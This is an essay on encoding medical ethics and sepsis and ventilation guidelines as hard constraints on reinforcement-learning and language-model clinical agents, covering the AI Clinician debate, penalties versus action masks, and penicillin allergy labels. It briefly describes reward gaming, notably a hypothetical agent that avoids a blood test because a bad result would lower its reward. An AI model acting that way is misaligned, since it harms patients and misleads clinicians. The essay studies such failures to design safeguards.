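# Medical ethics and clinical guidelines as hard constraints on learned decision-making agents

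## Learned agents in medicine and what a hard limit on them means

A learned decision-making agent is a computer program that chooses a series of actions using a rule it has derived from data, whereas older medical software followed rules that people wrote by hand. Researchers and companies have built such agents to set drug doses and ventilators, allocate hospital beds and renew prescriptions. Doctors and nurses who do this work must stay within limits set by ethical principles, clinical guidelines, contraindications and the law. Some of those limits can also bind a learned agent if its builders turn them into hard constraints. A hard constraint is a limit that every decision must respect, whatever the expected gain from breaking it. A soft constraint discourages breaches or keeps them rare on average, but still allows them.

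The agents studied longest are treatment policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a numerical score, called the reward, which sequences of actions tend to end well. *Beyond Prediction*, a survey of the field by Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025), lists chemotherapy dosing and intensive-care ventilation among the method's uses. It also covers controllers of patient flow, which allocate beds, schedule staff or sort arrivals in an emergency department. These controllers don't prescribe treatment, but leaving a patient waiting for six hours can cause harm, just as a wrong dose can.

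Language-model agents are newer. A large language model issues commands in clinical software, such as ordering a test, answering a patient's message, or renewing a repeat prescription (as in a pilot in Utah). Its behavior comes from general training on text and from written instructions, and often no reward describes the clinic's aims. In those cases, a safeguard that works by changing such a reward can't be used.

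### One patient, reviewed every four hours

Suppose a medical team reviews a patient's ventilator settings every four hours. At each review, the agent receives the patient's state, which consists of age, diagnosis, blood oxygen, blood pressure, recent laboratory results and present settings. It then picks an action, which is a combination of three settings: the share of oxygen in the gas (FiO₂), the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths (PEEP) and the volume of each breath (tidal volume). Nobody can predict with certainty what state the patient will be in four hours later, so each possible state is assigned a probability. The reward is a number that someone has to choose, for instance +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, written π(a|s), the probability of choosing action a in state s.

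The example is close to real research. The review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in acute respiratory distress syndrome management* (2025) describes EZ-Vent, a program trained on more than 26,000 ventilated cases to suggest raising or lowering the same three settings.

These parts form a Markov decision process, or MDP. In *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) write it as (S, A, r, γ, P), where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, r the reward, γ a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and P the transition probabilities. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, E[Σ γᵗrₜ], where the return is the discounted sum of rewards over all steps t. With γ = 0.99 and eighteen steps (three days of four-hour reviews), a final reward of 100 is worth 0.99¹⁸ × 100, or about 83, at the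 outset. Without discounting, if survival earns 100 and death −100, a treatment with 80% survival is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60 points, and each additional percentage point of survival adds two.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If the state doesn't record that a patient's lung collapsed yesterday, the program can't distinguish that patient from one with the same recorded state whose lung didn't collapse.

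A program can learn a board game by trial and error, but developers can't let an untrained policy experiment with breath volumes on patients. They mostly rely on offline learning, in which the program derives its policy from past records without trying any actions itself. These records contain only what clinicians chose to do. If clinicians never took an action in a given state, the program has to extrapolate the action's value, and Riachi and colleagues report that offline methods are prone to overestimating it.

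Evaluating the finished policy runs into the same shortage. The usual technique, importance sampling, weights each recorded patient history by the product, over all steps, of the new policy's probability for the recorded action divided by the clinicians' probability for it. Histories in which the policy and the clinicians disagree therefore get almost no weight. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, report that this weighting reduced a cohort of 3,855 sepsis patients to an effective sample of a few dozen. As a rough illustration of how this can happen, if policy and clinician agree with 80% probability at each of eighteen independent reviews, they agree throughout in 0.8¹⁸, or 1.8%, of histories, which is about 69 of the 3,855 patients. Gottesman and colleagues conclude that learning from records is most reliable for refining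 existing practice and less reliable for finding new treatments.

### Why a good reward is not enough

Attempts to design a reward careful enough to make separate limits unnecessary have so far been discouraging. Gottesman and colleagues warn that rewarding blood-pressure targets alone could produce an agent that causes long-term harm with excessive vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the vessels. Riachi and colleagues recount the case of a sepsis policy with a richer reward, which penalised a high score for organ failure. The policy ended up recommending less aggressive treatment for the most severely ill, because in the records those patients had received aggressive treatment and still had bad scores. The data contained no untreated severe cases, so the program could not learn that leaving such patients untreated is worse. Riachi and colleagues also describe a hypothetical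 agent that orders tests and avoids the blood test that would reveal a worsening infection, because the bad result would lower its reward.

Even if all of this were fixed, a return would still be a sum, so an agent that maximises it will accept any act if it gains enough reward in exchange. Some limits also do not depend on outcomes. A competent patient's refusal of ventilation holds even where ventilation would raise the chance of survival, but a reward based on survival gives the agent an incentive to override that refusal.

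### The AI Clinician and its critics

Most of this debate took shape around the AI Clinician, a system that Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues, mainly at Imperial College London, presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). It recommended doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor for intensive-care patients with sepsis, the organ failure that follows when the body's response to an infection goes wrong. Its developers divided records from a Boston hospital into four-hour steps, assigned each step to one of 750 patient states, and allowed 25 actions, combining five levels of fluid with five of vasopressor. The agent received a reward of +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. The developers reported that the agent's choices had, on average, a reliably higher estimated value than the clinicians' choices, and that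 in a separate set of patients mortality was lowest where the doses given had matched the agent's.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in most runs of the published results, a policy of giving no drugs had scored higher than the clinicians. They did not have the original code, so they rebuilt the system from its description, using one-hour steps and 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. Their version left a patient untreated for hours while mean arterial pressure (MAP) was below 65 mmHg, the usual target. They attributed this largely to importance sampling, which drops the hardest cases, and the deaths in them, from a policy's evaluation when the policy departs from what the clinicians did in those cases.

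The developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, replied within weeks in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They objected that the rebuilt model was a different model with a narrower group of patients, and that one patient's course proves nothing about the original. Both points seem right, and the untreated patient should not count against the 2018 system. They also explained that the estimate for the no-drug policy draws only on patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest, and that their own agent could not be a do-nothing policy because it gave more vasopressor than the clinicians did. That is a fair answer, but in giving it they also concede that a policy no doctor would follow can score highly in this kind of evaluation, which makes the agent's own high score somewhat less convincing.

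As a partial safeguard, the agent could choose only among actions that clinicians took fairly often. Komorowski and colleagues showed that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of clinicians had done what the agent recommended. In the other 237, nearly a third of the total, 5% or fewer had done so. Palmer and colleagues (2019), writing in *Critical Care*, were concerned that the agent recommended less fluid than clinicians gave, and that it is hard to tell whether giving less would help patients or is only associated with doing better. The developers called the system a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients.

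Treatment policies for sepsis are still at roughly that stage. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, August 2026) presents a steroid-dosing policy that again came from hospital records and was validated on a second set. A May 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (SEP-1 is the American quality measure for sepsis care), rates most of the evidence as retrospective and hypothesis-generating, enough for decision support but not for unsupervised use.

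The Imperial group tested the assumption that a doctor will catch a bad recommendation. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin and a screen of supposed AI advice that the researchers had written. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting requests for senior help. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones. Clinician review is therefore a valuable check but not a hard limit. Physicians might well catch fewer unsafe recommendations on a busy night shift, because the unsafe doses in the study were extreme and there was no time pressure.

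### Penalty, budget, prohibition

Builders can attach a limit to an agent in three ways. All three need a cost, which the software records separately from the reward. The cost at step t, cₜ, is 1 if the decision at that step breaches the limit and 0 otherwise.

- A penalty takes points off for each breach, so that the agent maximises E[Σ γᵗ(rₜ − λcₜ)], where λ is the size of the penalty.
- A limit on the average leaves the reward alone and sets a budget d: maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d, a problem known as a constrained MDP.
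- A limit on every decision takes the breach off the menu: in each state s the agent may choose only actions a for which c(s, a) = 0.

In a follow-up study of the AI Clinician, penalizing hazardous decisions reduced them far less than prohibiting them would have. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four hazards, such as giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with very low blood pressure, or the maximum vasopressor dose to one whose pressure is already high. They retrained the agent with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous decision. Clinicians had made 21,489 such decisions among the 984,269 in the records. The original agent would have made 20,079, and the retrained agent 18,929.

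Part of the reason may be that the agent can trade the penalty against estimated survival. With survival at +100 and death at −100, a penalty of 30 equals 15 percentage points of survival, so the agent will choose a penalized action whenever its estimated benefit is larger than that. In offline learning, the estimated benefit may not be real. Suppose five recorded patients in some state received a hazardous dose, and true survival is 80% with or without it. The chance that all five lived is 0.8⁵, or about one in three. If they did, the hazardous dose appears to be worth 100 points, against 60 for the alternative, and a penalty of 30 is too small to deter the agent. Coarse states may add to the problem, because the agent makes the same recommendation for every patient in a state, including those whose blood pressure is on the other side of the threshold.

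A larger penalty λ helps. If λ were above 200 points, the whole distance between death and survival, no single breach could in theory gain more than it lost, although one breach now might still be worthwhile if it averted two later. The guarantee would also depend on the program having learned the values correctly, which is in doubt.

A budget of 0.01 breaches per patient permits ten breaches among a thousand patients, and the formula allows all ten to fall on the same small group, such as patients on dialysis.

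Only a limit on every decision protects the individual patient, and software can enforce it without changing the agent's training. An action mask removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses, while a shield checks the chosen action and replaces it if it fails the check. Both restrict only the agent's actions, so the patient's blood pressure may still collapse after a permitted dose. They also depend on the recorded state, so they fail if a sensor is faulty. In some states the rules may leave no permitted action, and the agent then has to hand the case to a clinician, a step known as escalation.

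A wrong rule is also more dangerous when it is a hard constraint. Festor and colleagues think it likely that clinicians took some of the "unsafe" decisions knowingly. Some patients were near the end of life, and their doctors left low blood pressure untreated. Patients with bleeding around the brain and spasm of its blood vessels may receive vasopressors to make their blood pressure abnormally high. A mask without an exception for these patients would always block that treatment, whereas a penalty could still allow it.

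### Where the limits come from

How many exceptions a rule needs depends a good deal on its source. An ethical principle such as "first do no harm" does not specify a dose, and software cannot apply it until someone defines harm. Respect for a patient's refusal is also a principle, but a recorded refusal is about as clear a rule as medicine has.

A guideline recommendation is advice from a professional body on how to treat a typical patient, and it changes with the evidence. For septic shock, *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020) describes the traditional recommendation as a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, usually at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram, and vasopressors if shock persists, but adds that a single pressure target looks less and less appropriate. Komorowski and colleagues likewise cite trials that found no difference in mortality between targets. A hard limit at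 65 mmHg would hold an agent to a target that specialists dispute, even if the guideline changed.

A contraindication is a fact about the patient that rules out a treatment, such as a severe penicillin allergy. Like a mask, it pairs a condition with a forbidden action, but many contraindications are relative, and doctors accept the risk when the alternative is worse. Law differs from these other constraints in who may make exceptions. A doctor with good reasons can depart from a guideline but cannot waive a statute on who may sign for a controlled drug, however much the patient would benefit. Such statutes may also differ between states.

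### What a builder or reviewer has to settle

Before a ceiling on tidal volume can be imposed for ventilated patients, somebody has to decide whether it should be absolute and which patients it should cover. The ceiling must then be defined precisely. At 8 mL per kilogram of predicted body weight, which is calculated from height and sex, the ceiling is 560 mL for a patient with a predicted weight of 70 kg. If a programmer instead uses the patient's actual weight of 100 kg, the ceiling becomes 800 mL, and even flawless enforcement will allow the overstretching of the lungs that the rule exists to prevent. Developers can enforce the ceiling during training, with a filter at the moment of decision, or both. Testing has to find breaches even though the records contain few patients who were treated as the agent proposes.

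The limit also causes delays. A unit with 30 ventilated patients, each reviewed six times a day, makes 180 decisions a day. If the filter sends 5% of them to a doctor and each takes ten minutes, the doctor spends an hour and a half a day on nine calls while other patients wait.

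## Deciding which ethical and clinical rules should be absolute

Most medical rules should not become hard constraints. They have exceptions that nobody has written down, and a filter cannot make an exception that its programmers did not foresee. Before making a rule absolute, a builder should be able to answer yes to four questions, which are a rule of thumb and not an official standard:

- Can the software recognise a breach from the data it has?
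- Can clinicians list the exceptions in advance?
- Does the rule always leave a permitted alternative?
- Does breaking the rule where it applies do more harm than obeying it where it doesn't?

The alternative need not be the best treatment. *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes Frank Jackson's example of a physician who has three drugs for a skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but the physician cannot tell which is which. A rule against both B and C is a good rule even though it forbids the best drug, because drug A is still available and the patient loses little.

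Suppose the software blocks an action under a rule that may not apply to the patient. Let p be the probability that the rule applies, B the harm of breaking it when it does, and W the harm of blocking the action when it doesn't. Blocking does less harm on average than allowing the action if pB > (1 − p)W, or equivalently if p > W/(B + W). If B is nine times W, blocking does less harm on average when the rule has more than a 10% chance of applying.

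Choosing which rules should be absolute involves a trade-off, even though hard constraints are meant to rule trade-offs out. People make this choice in advance, after reviewing the evidence, and an agent that overestimates some benefit at the bedside cannot change it.

### The four principles as constraints

Medical ethics usually starts from four principles: non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy, justice and beneficence (doing good). In *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents*, Bisson, Voelker and colleagues (2026) ask how agents that work with little or no human oversight could uphold them. Each principle takes a different form in software.

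To make non-maleficence a hard constraint, clinicians list the forbidden actions for each patient state, and an action mask can then block those actions. They have to specify each prohibition individually because a general ban on harm would rule out chemotherapy and surgery.

Autonomy becomes a precondition that the agent may take an action only if valid consent covers it. If no consent is recorded, the precondition blocks the action, whereas a list of forbidden actions would allow any action not on it. The precondition therefore needs an exception for emergencies, in which doctors can generally treat an unconscious patient who has not refused.

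Builders can express justice as a bound on the difference between groups, |P(a | group 1) − P(a | group 2)| ≤ ε, where P is the probability that a patient in the group receives action a. Suppose an agent offers an intensive-care bed to 30 of 100 patients in one group and to 24 of 100 equally ill patients in another. The gap of six percentage points exceeds a bound of five, but no single decision caused the breach, and chance alone often produces gaps of that size in such small groups. Such a bound limits averages and cannot be applied to each decision. Builders can set an absolute rule against using a particular input, such as insurance status, although a postcode may carry some of the same information.

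Beneficence is mostly a quantity to maximise, so it belongs in the reward. No threshold marks when an agent has done enough good, so software has no clear breach to detect. A few duties to act are definite enough to be absolute, such as alerting a nurse when blood oxygen falls below a set level.

### Strong and conditional recommendations

Clinical guidelines look more promising than ethical principles as a source of hard constraints, because they contain numbers and graded recommendations. Many guideline panels use the GRADE system (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluations). The current international sepsis guideline, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), uses it and gives each graded recommendation two separate labels.

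One label gives the strength of the recommendation. A strong recommendation, worded "we recommend", means most if not all patients in the situation should receive the treatment, or avoid it. A conditional one, worded "we suggest", means the right choice may vary with the patient's values, the circumstances and the available resources. The other label gives the certainty of the evidence, from high to very low.

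Prescott and colleagues describe conditional recommendations as "less likely to be suitable for rigid performance metrics or enforcement", which is a good reason not to build them into a filter. A strong recommendation may also be unsuitable, because it applies to "most if not all" patients, which leaves room for exceptions, and because a panel can make one on very weak evidence. The table below applies the four questions to six recommendations from the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines*, the online list of the 2026 recommendations. In the table, ARDS is acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure.

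| Recommendation | Strength | Certainty of evidence | Suitable as a hard limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not use starch solutions for resuscitation | Strong | High | Yes. Software can see the order, and salt solutions are an alternative. |
| In ARDS, use breaths of 6 mL/kg and not more than 10 mL/kg | Strong | High | Yes, as a cap on the setting. |
| In ARDS, aim to keep plateau pressure at or below 30 cmH₂O | Strong | High | Not as it stands. The pressure depends partly on the patient's lungs. |
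| In septic shock, aim at first for a mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg and not higher | Strong | Moderate | No. It is a target with a tolerance. |
| In probable sepsis, give antibiotics at once, ideally within an hour | Strong | Very low | No. The diagnosis is often wrong. |
| In sepsis with poor blood flow to the tissues, give at least 30 mL/kg of fluid within three hours | Conditional | Low | No. |

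Even a strong recommendation based on high-certainty evidence can fail the test, as the limit on plateau pressure (the pressure in the lungs at the end of a breath in) does. The agent chooses the size of the breath, but the pressure also depends on how stiff the lungs are. Builders can still turn the limit into a rule about actions, such as forbidding the agent to enlarge the breath while the pressure is above 30 cm H2O.

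The advice on antibiotics is strong because septic shock kills so many patients and delay may increase deaths. But 10 to 30% of patients first treated for sepsis turn out to have a non-infectious or non-bacterial illness, according to Prescott and colleagues. They also cite two randomised trials in which earlier treatment did not reduce mortality, although most patients did not have shock and the differences in timing were small. A doctor can hold back when the diagnosis looks doubtful, but an agent under an absolute one-hour deadline would have to treat every patient the software had classed as a probable case. A safer hard rule would require the agent to call a doctor within minutes.

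The 2021 guideline recommended a blood pressure target of 65 mmHg or higher. The 2026 panel recommends 65 rather than a higher target, accepts a range of about 5 mmHg either way, and suggests 60 to 65 for patients aged 65 or over. In a trial the panel cites, with 2,463 patients of that age, 41.0% died within 90 days under the lower target and 43.8% under usual care. An agent with the 2021 target as an absolute minimum would raise the vasopressor dose of a 70-year-old with a pressure of 62, contrary to the 2026 suggestion.

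### A refusal of blood, a breath volume and a volume of fluid

Suppose an adult who has refused blood transfusions, as many Jehovah's Witnesses do, is bleeding after an operation. The software can recognise a breach if the refusal is a structured entry in the record, but probably not if it is only in a scanned letter. A rule against transfusing such patients has fairly few exceptions. The patient may have withdrawn the refusal or signed it under pressure, or it may cover red cells but not albumin. The agent can still propose fluids, drugs that reduce bleeding or another operation, though these may not save the patient.

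The comparison of harms fits this case badly, because a competent patient's refusal of blood holds even if the patient will die without it, and the harm of overriding that refusal can't be measured in lives lost. But if the record is mistaken, a patient who never refused blood may die for lack of it. The best answer is probably to bind the agent more tightly than the hospital. The agent may never order blood against a recorded refusal, but it must call a doctor at once, who can ask the patient or check the document. As long as a doctor comes, a mistake in the record then delays the transfusion by minutes.

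A cap on tidal volume passes the test more easily. The strong recommendation compares 6 mL/kg with more than 10, which for a patient with a predicted weight of 70 kg means 420 mL against more than 700 mL. Where to put the cap between them is a judgement. A cap of 8 mL/kg has some support, because the panel suggests 6 to 8 mL/kg for sepsis patients with respiratory failure but no ARDS, though on low-certainty evidence. A cap for every ventilated patient also doesn't depend on a diagnosis of ARDS, which clinicians often miss or make late, as the Society of Critical Care Medicine warns. The agent can always give a smaller breath. If that lets too much carbon dioxide build up, a blood test will show it, and the agent can refer the case to a doctor, who may allow larger breaths for a while.

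Suppose an 80 kg patient with heart failure arrives with septic shock. The guideline recommends giving at least 30 mL/kg of fluid within the first three hours, or 2.4 litres for this patient. Doctors often worry that so much fluid will overload a weak heart and flood the lungs. The recommendation is only conditional, and the panel advises clinicians to consider the individual patient and reassess often. The guideline mentions heart failure by name only in its advice on further fluid after the first 30 mL/kg.

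An automatic exemption for heart failure would also be hard to justify. Prescott and colleagues cite a retrospective study in which patients, including those with heart failure, were more likely to die if they did not receive 30 mL/kg within three hours. No prospective trial has compared different initial volumes. A separate guideline from the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine suggests *up to* 30 mL/kg. If a builder made both pieces of advice absolute, the only permitted volume would be 2.4 litres.

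Even a ceiling of 50 mL/kg is doubtful as an absolute rule, though it might seem safer than a minimum. The panel says that harm from fluid generally occurs at volumes far above the minimum, for example more than 50 mL/kg, which is 4 litres for this patient. But in an observational study of 612 American hospitals that the panel also cites, patients who received a median of 4.0 litres were less likely to die than those who received much less or much more. The 50 mL/kg figure might instead serve as the latest point at which the agent has to stop and ask a doctor, though that point should probably come much earlier for a patient with heart failure.

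### How penicillin labels turn a good rule into a harmful one

There are good reasons to make "never give penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it" a hard constraint. A severe reaction can kill, other antibiotics usually exist, and software can compare the prescription with the allergy list. But most penicillin allergies on these lists are wrong. About 10% of people in the United States report a penicillin allergy, but less than 1% of the whole population is truly allergic, according to CDC's *Removing Inaccurate Antibiotic Allergy Labels*. Among hospital patients, 5 to 15% report the allergy, and testing fails to confirm it in more than 90% of those who do, according to the systematic review *Effectiveness, barriers, and facilitating factors of strategies for active delabeling*.

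Many penicillin allergy labels began as a viral rash in childhood or a headache that someone recorded as an allergy. Real allergies also fade, and Blumenthal, Lu and colleagues (2018) explain in *Risk of meticillin resistant Staphylococcus aureus and Clostridium difficile* that about 80% of people with an immediate penicillin allergy have lost it after ten years.

They also used British general-practice records to compare 64,141 adults with a newly recorded penicillin allergy with 237,258 similar adults who had taken penicillin and had no such record. Over an average of six years, the patients with a recorded allergy received about four times as many macrolides and twice as many fluoroquinolones, two common kinds of substitute antibiotic. After adjustment for other differences, their rate of MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, was 69% higher, and their rate of *Clostridium difficile*,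 which causes severe diarrhoea, was 26% higher. The study attributes 55% of the extra MRSA risk and 35% of the extra *C. difficile* risk to the substitute antibiotics.

In absolute terms, the differences were 49 cases of MRSA and 27 of *C. difficile* per 100,000 patients per year. Over the study's roughly 383,000 patient-years of labelled follow-up, that makes about 290 extra cases. About 140 of these, or one for every 460 labelled patients, would be due to the substitute drugs. The added risk is small for each patient, and because the study was observational, some of it may come from differences that the adjustment missed. But a hard rule would impose that risk on everyone with a label.

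It is unclear whether penicillin allergy labels also raise mortality. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Association between penicillin allergy labels and serious adverse events in hospitalized patients*, combined several studies and reported a 6% higher risk of death. But their table gives a 17% lower risk for the largest study, which supplied 981,291 of the 1,200,785 participants, and the two figures are hard to reconcile.

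If 5% of allergy labels are correct (p = 0.05), blocking penicillin does less harm on average only if giving it to an allergic patient is more than 19 times as harmful as withholding it from a patient who could take it. The required ratio depends on who is in the group. At a Montpellier centre cited in the same meta-analysis, 382 of 1,884 people with a suspected allergy (20%) tested positive, so a ratio of about four would be enough. Blocking penicillin is clearly right for a patient who once nearly died after a dose, but probably wrong for one who faintly remembers a childhood rash and has a dangerous infection that penicillin treats best.

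A narrower rule would block penicillin only after a severe reaction or a positive test and send other labelled patients to a doctor. Of the labels that Blumenthal and colleagues studied, doctors had graded 5.5% as severe or worse, so an absolute block on those would affect about one labelled patient in eighteen. But doctors had graded 86% as "moderate", which suggests that some chose the grade without much care. Testing gives better information than these grades. *Risk of Self-Reported Penicillin Allergy Despite Removal of Penicillin Allergy Label* is a follow-up of the PALACE trial, in which giving low-risk patients a test dose by mouth was no worse than doing a skin test first. But even after a negative test, staff may fail to remove the label or put it back by mistake.

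Hospitals have already had to relax a related rule. Their software used to warn against giving cephalosporins, chemical relatives of penicillin, to anyone with a recorded penicillin allergy. *Suppressing the Penicillin-Cephalosporin Allergy Cross-Reactivity Alert* (Russell, Krekel and colleagues, 2023) describes a health system that turned off the alert for non-serious reactions only. *Association Between Removal of a Warning Against Cephalosporin Use*, a study of about 4.4 million patients, found that cephalosporin use among patients with a recorded penicillin allergy rose at the site that removed the warning, compared with a site that kept it. The warnings affected prescribing even though doctors could ignore them, whereas an agent could not override a mask.

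There is less evidence that patients do better without the alert. In *Impact of silencing automated penicillin cross-reactivity alerts on perioperative antibiotic prescribing*, use of cefazolin, a cephalosporin that surgeons often prefer, rose from 33% to 39% among patients labelled as allergic to penicillin after the alert was silenced. Their wound infection rate did not improve. It went from 2.9% to 4.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.32).

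### Exceptions nobody listed and rules that collide

One objection to using clinical guidelines as hard constraints is that they are defeasible, meaning that they hold by default but a further fact about the patient can override them. The sepsis panel suggests balanced salt solutions over ordinary saline, but prefers saline for patients with a traumatic brain injury. It allows albumin for patients with cirrhosis but says to avoid it after a brain injury. The panel could list these exceptions, but no panel can list every exception a good doctor would make.

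Builders can narrow a rule until it covers only patients for whom exceptions are rare, and list the remaining exceptions. But checking each exception requires more data. If a rule has ten exceptions, and the record entry used to check each one is correct 99% of the time, all ten entries are correct for only about 90% of patients (0.99¹⁰), assuming the errors are independent. If a patient has an unlisted exception, a doctor still has to notice it.

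Another objection to absolute rules is that guidelines for different diseases can conflict when a patient has several. Rules can contradict each other only if at least one requires action, because doing nothing obeys every prohibition. This is a reason to make most hard rules prohibitions. Software can search for contradictions before the agent is used, but a set of prohibitions can still rule out every treatment. For example, a patient with septic shock may also have an old record of a penicillin allergy, failing kidneys and a heart rhythm disorder. One rule blocks penicillins and cephalosporins, another blocks gentamicin because it can damage the kidneys, and a third blocks fluoroquinolones because they can disturb the heart rhythm. If the agent has no other antibiotics to choose from, it can't treat the infection.

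A priority order helps when the rules together block treatment. A hospital might put the law and valid refusals first, then severe contraindications, then prohibitions based on strong recommendations and high-certainty evidence. It might leave conditional recommendations in the agent's reward function or show them as advice. A penicillin allergy label that was never confirmed by testing would rank low. The agent could then tell the doctor which rules had blocked treatment and point out that the penicillin label was the weakest, and the doctor could set it aside.

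If the rules are ranked in a strict order, a tiny risk under a higher rule outweighs a grave one under a lower rule. People also disagree about the ranking. Bisson and colleagues observe that some societies give more weight to the community's welfare and others to the individual's choice, and no clinical trial can settle that disagreement.

### Absolute rules when the facts are uncertain

Even a precisely worded prohibition is hard to apply when nobody knows whether it covers the case at hand. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Smith and Jackson (2006) use this problem to argue against absolute moral rules in general. Tarsney describes their central example in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are each about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can save each group only by shooting the skier responsible. The moral rules in the example require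 killing a deliberate murderer to protect others and absolutely forbid killing an innocent person, but you cannot tell whether either skier knows what he is doing.

If any chance of innocence forbids the shot, the same standard would forbid almost every action, since almost nothing is certain. For the same reason, a prohibition that requires certainty of innocence would never apply. The natural compromise is to forbid shooting when the probability of innocence is above a threshold t. But suppose t is 5% and each of two skiers independently has a 4% chance of being innocent. The rule then permits each shot on its own but forbids the two together, because the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%.

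Similarly, suppose an agent may prescribe penicillin whenever the chance of a true allergy is below 5%. If it gives the drug to twenty patients with a 4% chance each, the chance that at least one is allergic is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%. The agent has then probably given penicillin to someone who is allergic, even though every prescription followed the rule.

Tarsney defends thresholds and tries to derive one from stochastic dominance instead of picking it. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose you may have promised to help a friend paint her house this afternoon, but you would rather go to a game. Suppose also that keeping a promise has infinite value and breaking one has infinitely negative value. If you made no promise, painting is worth 5 and the game 20. When the chance that you promised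 is 50%, painting dominates the game, so you ought to paint. At 49%, painting no longer dominates, because it has only a 49% chance of being worth at least 20, while the game has a 51% chance. In the simplest cases, then, the threshold is one half.

A threshold of one half is far too lenient for medicine, where nobody would accept a 49% chance of a fatal allergic reaction. Tarsney concedes this for grave prohibitions and treats one half as a minimum level of caution. He also recognizes that if the threshold depends on how serious the breach would be, the view moves towards weighing expected harms, and the prohibition loses much of what made it absolute. The formula p > W/(B + W) sets the threshold this way. A hospital that uses it should admit that its morality is not absolute, even though its enforcement is.

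In the case of the two skiers, he judges each choice separately and does not judge the combination. This seems right for patients. The alternative is a shared limit on risk, under which the twenty-first patient could be refused penicillin because treating the first twenty had reached the limit. Repeated doses for one patient are different because the risks fall on the same person. Those risks are also not independent, since someone who tolerated the first dose is much less likely to react to the second.

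But judging each choice separately works less well for software. Tarsney describes a person with one button that imposes a 1% risk of death on each of a thousand innocent people, to save ten others for each of them. The chance that at least one dies is 99.996%. Pressing a thousand separate buttons could naturally be described as a thousand choices, but pressing this button is a single choice. A hospital that switches on an agent for a thousand patients is making a very similar choice. It can truthfully tell each patient that the risk is small, but it also knows that someone will almost certainly be harmed, and no choice of threshold removes that tension.

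### Override conditions and preference profiles

If the rules will always lack some exceptions and some conflicts have no agreed ranking, people must be able to step in. Bisson and colleagues propose that a practitioner, the patient or the patient's representative should be able to question or reject any decision by a medical agent, and that the system should record who did so. Builders would also define in advance when a human must be involved, such as for a high-risk intervention or an irreversible outcome.

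The proposal is a short viewpoint article with no tests or numerical thresholds. "Irreversible" also needs a careful definition, because it applies to a death caused by the agent withholding treatment as well as to an operation. A builder who checks only the agent's actions will miss its omissions.

They also propose a structured preference profile for each patient, made up of advance directives, surveys of values and an optional questionnaire on ethical views, and updated as circumstances change. The parts of this profile should differ in force. A valid advance directive that refuses ventilation is specific enough to be a hard constraint. A survey answer such as "quality of life matters more to me than length of life" does not rule out any particular action, and is better used to adjust the reward or to prompt a conversation.

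Bisson and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a fictional 67-year-old who has metastatic pancreatic cancer, has already had two lines of treatment, and wants aggressive treatment whatever the prognosis. In one version, the agent recommends palliative care against the patient's wishes, and in the other it gives a third line of chemotherapy, which proves severely toxic, and the patient dies. Requiring consent would not decide this case, because it lets patients refuse treatment but gives them no right to demand it. Prohibiting harmful drugs would not decide it either, because the patient accepts the harm. The agent should hand the decision to an oncologist, who can find out what the patient hopes to gain from a few more weeks.

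## Writing guidelines as rules a machine can check

Guideline panels write for doctors, who fill in whatever a sentence leaves out. Software can't do this, so before a machine can check an agent against a recommendation, somebody has to rewrite it as exact conditions and actions, called a formalised guideline. The limit on breath size for ventilated patients is a useful example because it already contains numbers and seems to need little rewriting.

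### From a sentence to a decision rule

The American Thoracic Society (2017) and two partner societies strongly recommend tidal volumes of 4 to 8 mL per kilogram of predicted body weight and a plateau pressure below 30 cmH₂O for all patients with ARDS. In the main trial of low tidal volumes, 31.0% of patients on low volumes died before discharge, compared with 39.8% of those on higher volumes, according to OpenAnesthesia's *lung protection ventilation pressure goal*.

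A man 175 cm tall has a predicted body weight, W, of 50 + 0.91 × (175 − 152.4), or 70.6 kg. For him, 4 mL/kg is about 282 mL, 6 mL/kg about 423 mL and 8 mL/kg about 565 mL. For a woman of the same height, the formula starts from 45.5 instead of 50, which lowers the 8 mL/kg figure by 36 mL.

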